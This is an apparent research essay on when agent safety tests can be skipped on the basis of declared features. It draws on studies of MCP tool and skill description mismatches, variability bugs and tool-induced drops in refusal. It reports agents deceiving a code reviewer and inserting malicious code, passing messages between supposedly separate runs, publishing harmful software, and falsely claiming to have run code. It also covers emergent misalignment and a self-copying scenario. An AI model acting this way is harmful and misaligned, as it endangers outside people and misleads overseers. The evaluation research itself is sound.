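A sample of 30 can reveal that an applicability rule is badly wrong, but it will usually miss a rare failure. Kaur calculates how often an evaluation finds no harm even though the system has a given harm rate. The table extends that calculation to 30 tests:

| True failure rate | Clean result with 30 tests | With 250 tests | With 2,100 tests | Tests needed to bring this below 5% |
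|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 74% | 8.1% | Almost 0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 77.9% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 81.1% | 29,956 |

A failure rate of one in 1,000 could matter a great deal to a shop whose agent handles thousands of chats a week. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* makes the same point about unattended actions, where a 0.5% failure rate gives a 99.3% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions.

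A full run has the same weakness. If the agent passes all 100 tests in a category, the evaluator still can't conclude that it would handle every similar message safely. Even if the tests were a random sample of such messages, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 3%.

Test suites also tend to contain many versions of the same attack. Kaur uses a standard correction,

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

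where m is the average number of tests in each family of similar ones and ρ measures how strongly their results agree. If the 100 memory tests came from ten families of ten and ρ were 0.1, they would be worth about 53 independent tests. Kaur treats this as a rough guide. It doesn't affect the audit's limit for the 100 tests themselves, because the evaluator chose from them at random, but it weakens any conclusion about other messages.

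Customers may also write messages unlike those in the suite. Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, and found the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. But without some reason to think the test messages represent real ones, we can't use a test with no failures to put an upper limit on the failure rate after deployment.

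Forecasting may help with rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each message was to produce a harmful response. They found that the highest probability in a set of messages rises predictably as the set grows. This let them forecast harmful behaviour for up to about 1,000 times as many messages as they had tested.

Skilled attackers can also provide stronger evidence than a random sample. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 randomly sampled prompts that produced no harm, in a test of whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it uses, because the attackers learn from each reply.

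Evaluators need an unsafe system to estimate how often a campaign would succeed against one. For the code-execution category, the retailer could supply a copy of its agent with a code interpreter switched on. If the attackers can make the copy delete test records but repeatedly fail to make the real agent do so, evaluators have much better grounds for skipping the category than 30 clean tests could provide.

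## Are declared features accurate, and do they stay accurate?

An evaluator who skips tests based on a declared profile needs that profile to list everything the agent can reach, both at the assessment and afterwards. Several 2026 studies compare what developers declare with what their software does. Most cover tools and other add-ons, so their error rates are only a rough guide to how far to trust a whole agent's profile.

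### Tool descriptions compared with code

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software. A program called an MCP server offers tools, each with a name, a list of inputs and a description in ordinary language. The model chooses a tool by reading the descriptions and can't see the code. A developer filling in a profile may rely on the same descriptions.

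Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, checked the tools on 2,214 servers written in Python. For each tool, their program gathers the description, the code that runs when an agent calls the tool, and the functions that code calls, up to three levels deep. It asks a language model whether the description and the code agree, then asks separately whether they disagree, because models tend to give the answer that a question's wording suggests. If the answers conflict, a third query decides. When asked only the first question, the model detected just 47% of the mismatches in a set of real tools that the researchers had checked by hand.

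Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description. Among the other 17,030, the program found 1,907 mismatches (11.2%), and 35% of the servers had at least one. The researchers checked 200 tools that the program had marked as mismatched and 200 that it had marked as consistent. They found eight false alarms in the first group and five missed mismatches in the second. Because the program marked about 15,000 tools as consistent, it may have missed nearly 400 mismatches in total. Correcting for both kinds of error would put the true mismatch rate at about 13%.

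Many of these mismatches would do no harm to an evaluator who prunes tests. In the most common kind, at 35.4%, the description lists more than the code can do. If the retailer's profile wrongly listed a browser, the evaluator would run 100 unnecessary tests and miss nothing. Mismatches are dangerous when the description omits something the tool does. About a quarter of all mismatches were undisclosed side effects, such as changing stored data or sending information elsewhere. These affected roughly 470 tools, or 2.8% of those compared, and tools with undisclosed functions would add to that number.

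Shi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a weather tool. Its description mentions only weather queries, but the code also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. A developer who relied on the description would declare a weather lookup and leave out the data storage and the reporting to the analytics service.

*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found that 3,449 of 10,831 MCP servers had wrong explanations of inputs. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) drew 400 servers at random and found that 58.8% of their tools lacked optional safety annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked sample. An evaluator who judges declarations by those of well-known tools will probably trust other tools' declarations too much.

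### Skills that do more than they list

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. A skill's author can list the tools the skill uses in a header. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,309 skills from two online marketplaces in *Beyond Maliciousness*. They had a language model read every file in each skill and infer what the skill could do, then compared the result with the header.

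Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header listed any tools. Of those 770 lists, 59% left out something the skill could do, 39% included something it couldn't, and 22% matched what it could do. Some lists had both errors. Authors most often left out running commands and connecting to the network. The format has no checkable way to declare access to passwords and other credentials, so even a careful author can't give a complete list.

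The 59% overstates how often developers would give a false answer on a profile. A skill's header lists only the tools that the agent may use without asking the user first. The agent can still use other tools, so the author has little reason to make the list complete. A form with a "Yes" or "No" for every feature, like the telecoms conformance statements, might get more accurate answers. The rate also varied by marketplace, from 31% on one to 88% on the other. The researchers' own company makes the scanner that produced these figures, and no outsider has evaluated the scanner.

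The researchers also ran almost every skill once in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can do no outside damage. In these runs, 91 of the skills with tool lists used at least one ability that a list can express, and 54 of those 91 used one that was missing from their own list. This agrees with the analysis of the files, but some of the activity may have come from the agent running the skill rather than the skill itself.

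*SkillScope* (2026) suggests that evaluators would be wrong fairly often if they inferred an agent's features from its purpose instead of relying on declarations. It confirmed that 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or nearly 10%, took actions beyond what their task required. The retailer's evaluator therefore can't assume that an agent built to handle refunds can do nothing else.

### Why developers leave things out

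App stores have relied on self-declaration for longer. Since December 2020, Apple has asked developers to fill in a privacy label listing the data their app collects. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) examined iPhone apps whose labels said they collected no data. About 80% contained at least one tracking library, and 69% contacted a known tracking domain when first opened. The second figure is stronger evidence that labels were wrong, because an app may contain a library without using it. These labels resemble "no code execution" in a profile, because denying a feature makes the product look safer and spares the developer further questions.

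Developers usually make the opposite error in permission systems for phone apps, browser extensions and voice assistants. Pandey and colleagues point out that studies of those systems found developers asking for more access than they needed. They attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone blocks an app from using a permission it hasn't requested, so the app doesn't work if its developer leaves one out. A skill can still use a tool that its header omits.

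This is good evidence for treating enforced and unenforced declarations differently. If the retailer's system blocks every tool that the profile doesn't list, an omission will soon show up as a broken feature. If the profile is only a document, the agent works just as well without the missing entry, and the omission may go unnoticed.

### One tool can provide several features

A profile can list every tool correctly and still leave out features. Suppose a developer declares a shell, a tool that lets the agent run commands on the computer, and answers "No" to web browsing because the agent has no browser. Many computers come with commands that download web pages, so the agent can read hostile pages through the shell. An applicability rule based on the "web browsing" answer would skip the tests for attacks from those pages.

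The same shell could supply other features. The agent could write a script and run it, which is code execution. It could also save a note to a file and read it the next day, which is persistent memory. So the evaluator has to extend the declared list with whatever each tool makes possible:

declared tools: {shell}

reachable features: {shell, code execution, file access, persistent memory, web access}

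The evaluator should repeat this step until it adds nothing new, because a feature gained through one tool may open up others. Some entries also depend on the system's surroundings. For example, a firewall could remove web access, and wiping all files after each chat could remove memory.

Half of the skills that Pandey and colleagues studied showed evidence of being able to run shell commands, and 31% showed evidence of network access. So at least 19% showed evidence of shell access but not of network access. For those skills, a list of tools wouldn't reveal whether the agent could get online, because that depends on the computer the agent runs on.

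*After the Party* (2026), a paper on a registry of skills, distinguishes what a skill declares, what the host computer's policy allows, and what the agent does when it runs. The policy comes closest of the three to a list of reachable features.

### Internet access in two sets of security tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found in July 2026 that it had misjudged what agents would do with open internet access, a feature it had deliberately given them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, which AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most that the models could do.

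AISI expected the agents to use the internet to download tools. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also didn't specifically instruct the agents not to deceive people, because this hadn't seemed necessary.

In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its own model took such actions in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff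 stopped the runs within about an hour.

A declared profile for this test would have correctly listed internet access, but that access also gave the system other features. One agent left public messages that agents in other runs found and used, including instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. The agents could therefore pass information between runs that were supposed to be separate. An evaluator would have been wrong to skip tests of memory or of cooperation between agents on the grounds that each run started afresh.

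In another set of tests, the declaration itself was false. Anthropic reported four incidents in cybersecurity exercises that an outside partner had built. In all four, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this accidental access with the access AISI gave deliberately.

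Anthropic's first search for similar cases had the same problem as pruning, because it relied on the company's beliefs about when Claude could have reached the internet. It covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed others in which Claude also had access, including one of the four incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, looking first for signs of actual internet use, such as web addresses, and having a model review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

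*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to count a feature as absent because the model appears to understand that it shouldn't use it. In simulated versions of the AISI test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. It is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and staff will have to justify internet access each time they grant it.

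### Changes that void a skip decision

Even an accurate profile describes an agent at one moment. After a change, an evaluator may have to reconsider some or all of it, depending on what changed and why each category was skipped.

Suppose the retailer moves to a newer model and changes nothing else. If software outside the model blocks code execution, the evaluator can still skip those tests, because the block also applies to the new model. But the evaluator can no longer skip a category because the agent passed 30 sampled tests, since that sample measured the old model. Any other skip that relied on the old model's responses also lapses, for example where a scoring rule counts a dangerous plan as a failure. The new model may also accept sound or images. If it accepts sound and customers can send recordings, the evaluator can no longer skip the voice tests.

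The retailer might not know about the update. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* notes that model providers periodically release new versions, which can change a product's behaviour with no visible change to its own code.

After adding a tool, the evaluator should apply the rule again to every skipped category, because the tool may supply the missing feature, alone or together with other tools. Suppose the retailer's suite also had tests for smuggling out customer data, which apply only to agents that can see private data, read text from outsiders and send messages. The agent already sees order records and reads couriers' notes. An email tool would let it send messages too, so the evaluator would have to run these tests as well as any about email. Pandey and colleagues found this combination of abilities in 628 of the skills they studied.

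If developers add memory to an agent, the decision to skip the memory-poisoning tests no longer holds. The evaluator can also drop or rewrite tests that apply only to agents without memory, such as asking what the agent promised last week. Some tests that the agent passed may need a second chat, because a hostile instruction that had no effect at first could take effect later.

Agents can also gain memory without anyone deciding to add it. Pandey and colleagues found a group of skills with a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration. No other file in those skills mentions the script, and it never ran in the sandbox, so only someone who read the code would find it.

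When a skill is updated, any decision to skip a test because the old version lacked a feature is no longer valid. That may include all four of the retailer's skip decisions, since a skill can bring its own scripts. The code a skill depends on can also change while the skill's own files stay the same. Of the 2,871 skills that depended on other software, 99% had at least one dependency with no fixed version, so this could happen to them. MCP tools have a similar weakness. According to *MCP-38* (2026), the protocol has no built-in way to check that a tool is the same as when somebody approved it.

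The usual remedy is to record a hash, a short fingerprint of the code that changes whenever the code does. If the hash no longer matches, the evaluator knows to reconsider every decision that relied on that component. But the files on disk may differ from the code that runs. *SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an update in which the agent selected the repaired version of a skill, but a stored reference still ran the faulty one.

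Zhang and colleagues tested whether better records help an agent's operator recover from such faults. They asked two small models to choose a repair using the ordinary logs, version numbers and approval records. After the repair, the agent completed its next task without harm in 76 of 154 trials. It did so in 101 trials when the models also received records of the code that had actually run, and in 100 when a fixed rule compared hashes and stored references without a model. This suggests that the retailer could catch many out-of-date skip decisions with a simple automatic check of the running code, if someone records the right information.

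### Retesting a sample after a change

Rerunning the full suite after every change may cost too much, so the retailer might rerun a sample of the tests to check whether the agent's behaviour has changed. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how well this works for agents that repair software. It uses records of 58 benchmark runs: 45 reruns of the same agent, six runs of one agent with different models or settings, and seven runs across five agent frameworks (the software that surrounds the model).

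Their method starts from a recent full run and chooses the sample in four steps:

1. It groups the tasks by whether the agent passed or failed them.
2. It takes the record of what the agent did on each task and removes words that give away the result, such as "tests passed".
3. It converts each record into a list of numbers, so that similar behaviour gives similar lists.
4. It picks the tasks closest to the centre of each group.

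The researchers measured error as the gap between the success rate on the sample and on the full benchmark. With 10% of the tasks, the median error stayed below 5%, and the agents processed 345 million tokens instead of 3.44 billion. With samples of 5% or 10%, the new method lowered the average error modestly, by 3% to 11% compared with the best of the simpler methods. It reduced the worst error more, by 38% to 46% compared with an unlucky draw. Even the best simpler method could be off by as much as 35% on its worst draw.

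This method is useful for spotting a large change after an update. It is much less useful for checking a decision to skip tests, because it needs records from an earlier full run, and the retailer has none for the categories it skipped. A rise in the failure rate from 10% to 13% could also go undetected if the method is off by a few points. These benchmarks also measure capability, not safety, as do the ones Asgari and colleagues sampled.

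### Evidence carried over from an earlier system

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to software in the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. Engineers had reused this software from Ariane 4.

One part of the software prepared the unit for launch. It had no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff, but it kept running because of a requirement carried over from Ariane 4. It converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the unit stopped working. The backup unit ran the same software and had already failed in the same way.

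The Ariane 4 engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that these were physically limited or had a wide safety margin. This was reasonable for Ariane 4's flight path, and years of successful flights seemed to confirm it.

Nobody rechecked the reasoning for the new rocket. The unit's specification left out Ariane 5's flight path, so the supplier didn't test the unit against it. In tests of the whole system, engineers replaced the real units with simulations, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The board concluded that testing the real unit with the expected flight path would have exposed the fault.

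The retailer could make a similar mistake. Suppose the customer-service agent has an old code interpreter that serves no purpose, so an evaluator skips the code-execution tests. If the interpreter still runs, the agent can still fail those tests. The evaluator would first need to confirm that the interpreter had been removed or blocked.

A present-day rule also allows developers to reuse evidence from an earlier system. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it normally have to bring in independent evaluators to assess each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. They can leave out this outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks they have already assessed and found acceptable. In outline, the code sets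 three conditions for each risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, access to tools or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

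This is stricter than pruning on a declared profile, because the developer has to compare the two models and run new tests. The benchmarks could catch a rise in ability that the developer hadn't expected. The other two conditions depend on what the developer foresees and knows, so a developer could make the same mistake as the Ariane engineers, who knew that the flight path had changed but didn't connect this with an old decision about number formats.

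Ability benchmarks may also miss changes in a model's behavior. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models were safer, so relying on older results would have overstated their risk. But the gap shows how much models from one developer can differ, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe.

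### What would settle the question

The studies of tools and skills show that unenforced declarations are often incomplete. They don't show how often an incomplete profile leads an evaluator to skip a test that the agent would fail. To find out, researchers would have to audit the profiles of agents in use, perhaps like this:

1. Draw agents at random, since Afsar's results suggest that a hand-picked sample would look better than the rest.
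2. Have someone other than the developer draw up a second profile from the code, settings and dependencies.
3. Log the agent's use of tools, files and the network for several weeks.
4. Compare the declared profile with the second profile and the logs, and count the undeclared features that would have changed a skip decision.
5. Run the skipped tests for those agents and count the failures.
6. Repeat the comparison some months later to see how many profiles have gone out of date.

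Researchers have developed methods for some of these steps. In *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills*, Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) treat a skill's description as a set of claims and check them against the skill's code, dependencies, settings and behaviour before writing security tests. Pandey and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor could sign a profile and tie it to the exact version inspected, though they haven't built such a system. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) recommend logging tools that run outside the agent's environment.

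Logs alone would undercount an agent's features. Half of the skills that Pandey and colleagues studied appeared able to run shell commands, but only about one in twelve did so during its single run in the sandbox. An agent may have a feature for months before a customer's request leads the agent to use it, so the second profile matters as much as the logs.

The size of the audit matters too. By the rule of three, if researchers examined 100 randomly chosen agents and found no undeclared feature that would change a skip decision, up to about 3% of agents could still have one. That might satisfy an evaluator worried about minor failures, but probably not one worried about code execution.

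A single retailer could run a smaller check without waiting for such a study. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest planting canaries, hidden random values that an agent has no legitimate reason to see, to detect when it has accessed something off limits. The retailer could put one canary on a private web page and another in a note from an earlier chat, then ask the agent for them. If the agent repeated either value, the profile would be wrong, and the evaluator would have to run the skipped tests.

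## Do failures stay in the category a feature suggests?

Even if an audit confirms the retailer's whole profile, the evaluator could be wrong to skip the four categories, because the agent may fail their tests even without the missing features. The proof's necessity condition rules this out, but nobody can confirm that condition by inspecting the agent alone, since it also depends on what the tests require.

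The presence or absence of one feature can also cause failures that show up in tests about something else. Software engineers have catalogued these cross-category failures in ordinary programs, and several 2026 studies have looked for them in AI models.

### Bugs that appear when a feature is off

Many programs let users switch features on or off when they build the software. A variability bug occurs only with some of these settings. In *42 Variability Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, Abal, Brabrand and Wąsowski studied bugs that developers had already fixed in the core of the Linux operating system.

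They explain the idea with a short program that sets x to 1 and later divides 2 by x. In between, a feature called INCR adds 1 to x, and another called DECR subtracts 1.

| INCR | DECR | Value of x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 1 | 2 |
| On | Off | 2 | 1 |
| On | On | 1 | 2 |
| Off | On | 0 | Crash |

The program crashes only when DECR is on and INCR is off. A tester who turned on every feature would miss the bug because INCR hides it. *A Variability Fault Localization Approach for Software Product Lines* (2021) describes a method that uses this effect to help locate such bugs.

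One of the real Linux bugs involves VLANs, which divide a physical network into several virtual ones. If someone builds Linux without VLAN support, the system still calls a stand-in function when a VLAN packet arrives, and that function always triggers an error. A tester who skipped the VLAN tests because the system had no VLAN support would miss this bug.

*Variability Bugs in Highly-Configurable Systems* (Abal, Melo and colleagues, 2017) later extended the collection to 98 bugs, with bugs from the Apache web server, a set of Unix tools called BusyBox, and Marlin, which controls 3D printers.

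| Condition for the bug to occur | 42 bugs in Linux | 98 bugs in four systems |
|---|---|---|
| Particular settings of two or more features | 30 | 57 |
| Particular settings of three or more features | 12 | 22 |
| At least one feature off | 22 | 49 |

Switching off a single feature was enough to trigger 20 of the 98 bugs. In Linux, 30 bugs involved a feature defined in a different part of the kernel from where the error occurred. Of the 155 features involved across all the bugs, 139 appeared in only one bug each, so the bugs were not concentrated in a small group of features.

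These counts show that missing features cause real failures, but not how often, because Abal and colleagues chose the bugs for variety and warn against drawing statistical conclusions from them. A compiler, which turns source code into a working program, would have caught 42 of the 98 bugs if run with the right settings, but it would not catch an AI agent's unsafe behaviour.

### How many settings have to interact

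An applicability rule is usually based on one feature at a time, so it matters whether failures depend on one feature or several. Combinatorial testing is used to find faults that occur only under a particular combination of settings. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with a choice of three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. Of the 36 possible combinations, 34 are allowed, and nine tests are enough to include every allowed pair of settings.

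Qin and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of real faults, in which tests covering every pair of settings could detect over 70% of the faults and tests covering every group of three could detect about 90%. In a similar study, tests had to cover every group of six settings to detect nearly all the faults.

Few faults need a long list of conditions, which helps anyone designing tests. But a sizeable minority depended on three or more settings, which is less reassuring for anyone using a rule with one required feature per category. A rule can include combinations, as the telecoms expressions do with AND, OR and NOT, but only those its author has thought of.

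These figures come from ordinary software, where a setting usually switches particular lines of code on or off. In an AI agent, adding a tool also changes the text the language model reads, which could affect how the model handles any request.

### The same model with and without tools

Researchers can look for cross-category failures by giving a model the same harmful requests with and without tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 models that accept both text and images. The tools let the model zoom in on an image, label its contents, read its text, or analyse it with code. In one example, the user sends a picture of someone picking a pocket and asks how to do it.

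On all three benchmarks in the study, every model refused harmful requests less often when it had tools. The refusal rate fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Some of these tools could hardly do any damage themselves, so an evaluator would have had little reason to connect them with harmful requests.

When the researchers replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image unchanged, the failure rate was 34.2%, compared with 34.0% for the real tool. The extra failures therefore seem to come from the process of using tools, not from anything the zoom tool revealed. Repeating the user's request and image just before the final answer reduced the failures, which suggests that the original request has less influence on the model after tool use. Takehi and colleagues also found more failures in runs with more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence, because refusing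 usually requires no further tool calls.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the change from chatbot to agent into steps. They gave eight models harmful requests from AgentHarm under these conditions:

1. The model replies as an ordinary chatbot.
2. Its instructions describe it as an agent, but it has no tools.
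3. It can see the tools, but the researchers tell it to reply in ordinary prose.
4. It can see the tools, and the researchers tell it to use them.

The second condition made little consistent difference. In the third, refusal rates fell in all eight models, by 6 to 39 points in the version that removed a conflicting instruction to call tools. In the fourth, refusal rates were 16 to 84 points lower than the chatbot's. Part of this gap could come from different scoring methods, since a second model judged the chatbot's replies while the researchers checked the tool runs for particular harmful calls.

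How developers describe tools may also matter. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, measured how clearly three models' internal activity differed between harmful and harmless requests. Adding tool descriptions in the usual structured format weakened this distinction more than adding any other part of the agent's instructions did. Rewriting the same descriptions as plain text restored much of it.

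The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that some of these models failed to refuse:

| Study | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Takehi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Takehi and colleagues | GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Gemma-4-12B | 6.5% | 22.0% |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9% | 90.4% |
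| Pan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 97% |

The size of the effect depends on the model and the requests. The increases for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were far smaller than those for Llama-3.1-8B, a small, older model. The two Llama results without tools also differ widely, because the researchers used different sets of requests.

The retailer's evaluator would catch these extra failures by running the harmful-request tests on the real agent, with its order-lookup and refund tools connected, instead of relying on results for the same model as a chatbot. After the retailer adds a tool, the evaluator also needs to rerun other tests besides those about that tool.

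The results from the fake zoom tool and from tools that a model could see but not use also suggest that a blocked feature might still affect safety. Suppose the retailer blocks an old code interpreter but leaves its description in the agent's instructions. The agent can't run code, but reading the description might still make it less likely to refuse other requests. None of these researchers tested this, so it is an inference. The retailer could avoid the problem by deleting the description too.

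### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A chatbot's refusal is also a poor guide to what the same model will do with tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. They then gave each model tools and matching versions of the requests it had refused as a chatbot. Between 10% and 52% of these versions led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model.

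The researchers had reworded the requests to mention the tools, which may account for some of the difference. The lowest figure, for Command R 7B, could also mislead, because the model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests but every one of those calls was unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the instructions cut the rate for Gemma 3 27B from 25% to 3%, but for Qwen3-14B only from 63% to 39%.

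Sometimes a model refuses a request in words but acts on it in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, mostly with prompts designed to get around their safeguards. With neutral instructions, GPT-5.2 refused in words but also made a forbidden tool call in 21% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 2%. An evaluator who read only the final message would count these runs as safe.

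Cartagena and Teixeira also found no detectable drop in attempts at forbidden calls when software blocked those calls, although their experiment could have missed a drop of less than about 10 points. An evaluator who skips a category because of such a block could therefore miss failures, since some scoring rules count attempts.

### Failures that a missing feature can cause

The comparisons with tools show what happens when a model gains a feature. Failures caused by a missing feature are more directly relevant to deciding which tests to skip.

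Transluce, a research organisation, described an example in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). The OpenAI model it tested had no tool for running code, yet it often claimed to have run some. In one conversation it claimed to have used Python to find a large prime number, but the number wasn't prime. When users questioned such claims, the model invented more details, including a laptop it had used to run the code. A model with a working code tool could have run the program.

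The retailer's agent could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a customer asks it to recalculate a refund on 14 items, and it gives the wrong total and says it has run the calculation. Any claim by the agent to have run code must be false, because it can't run code. But if the only tests for such claims are in the code-execution category, the evaluator will skip them for that same reason.

Transluce's examples come from one early model, so they don't show how often current agents do this. But the tests are easy to give to any agent that accepts text. A suite could include a few requests for each missing feature, such as to open a link, play a recording or recall last week's chat. An evaluator could find more cases with a tool like SafeAudit.

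### Narrow training and broad failures

A developer can also change an agent through further training (fine-tuning) without adding or removing any feature on the profile. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including harmful advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

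In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas. When researchers changed the training requests so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, the broad misbehaviour almost disappeared. They suggest that the apparent intention behind the examples, and not just the code, affects what the model learns.

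The experiment shows that the subject of the training data is a poor guide to which tests to rerun. If the retailer fine-tuned its agent to write code for staff, an evaluator who reran only the programming tests could miss new failures in the agent's answers to customers. But the experiment used deliberately harmful examples, so it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning on customer-service chats would have the same effect.

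Fine-tuning, like changing the model, invalidates a decision to skip a test if that decision relied on the agent's earlier behavior, but not if it relied only on a missing feature.

### Predicting one category from another

An evaluator might hope good results in the six categories they ran predict good results in the four they skipped. Li and colleagues tested a similar idea by running 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and comparing how the models ranked on each. The benchmarks covered harmful requests, hidden instructions in material the agent reads, and agents that break rules to meet a goal.

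Kendall's W measures how closely the benchmarks' rankings of the models agree. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if the models' combined ranks are all equal. Here W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), which is no evidence of agreement. Four random rankings would average 0.25. A model's position on one benchmark therefore gave little indication of its position on the others.

A sample of 12 models and four benchmarks is small, and the benchmarks differ in their methods as well as their subjects. If failures really are separate, removing one feature might affect only a few kinds of failure, as supporters of scoping expect. But the evaluator then can't assume that an agent that handles refund fraud well would also resist memory poisoning, and needs a reason specific to the memory tests to skip them.

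Another possible shortcut is to describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are unlikely to show how an agent built on the same model would act. They give four reasons:

- An agent receives much longer and messier information than a short description of a scenario.
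- It can take many different actions, while a questionnaire often offers a few fixed answers.
- It acts repeatedly and responds to the results.
- The model processes information differently when it works inside an agent.

In one of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow, and must answer whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent might have to infer the same facts from an upbeat company email among unrelated messages. It might not notice the opportunity to copy itself, or might act on it without being asked. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their reasons for expecting such differences preliminary and say the question remains open, but the tool comparisons also support their view.

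The retailer's evaluator shouldn't replace the code-execution tests with the question "Would you delete the order records if you could run code?" Typing out a voice request is different because the agent receives the actual request through the channel that customers use. The evaluator can then see whether the agent reveals an address or pays a refund.

### Which skipped tests need the missing feature

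Supporters of scoping can accept most of this evidence. The tool comparisons found extra failures on harmful requests, which the retailer's evaluator tests anyway. If the evaluator tests the real agent, pruning doesn't hide those failures. Models in these comparisons also refused more often without tools, so a missing tool may make an agent safer overall.

They can also point out that some tests really do depend on one feature. The mistake is to assume that every test in a category has the same requirement. The retailer's four skipped categories divide like this:

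| Category | Tests that need the feature | Tests the agent could fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of code execution | Tests that fail only if a script changes or deletes something | Tests that count dangerous plans or false claims to have run code |
| Attacks through web pages | Tests in which the agent has to open a page or click a button | Hostile text that arrives in a customer's message or an order record |
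| Memory poisoning | Tests that plant a false rule in one chat and look for its effect in another | Tests that plant and use the false rule in the same chat |
| Voice attacks | Tests that depend on imitating a voice or on hidden sounds | Requests that work equally well in writing |

Code execution comes closest to depending on a single feature, as long as its tests score only damage that a script has done.

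The web tests that don't require a browser still apply to the retailer's agent. It reads order records all day, and Li and colleagues note that database records can also contain hidden instructions.

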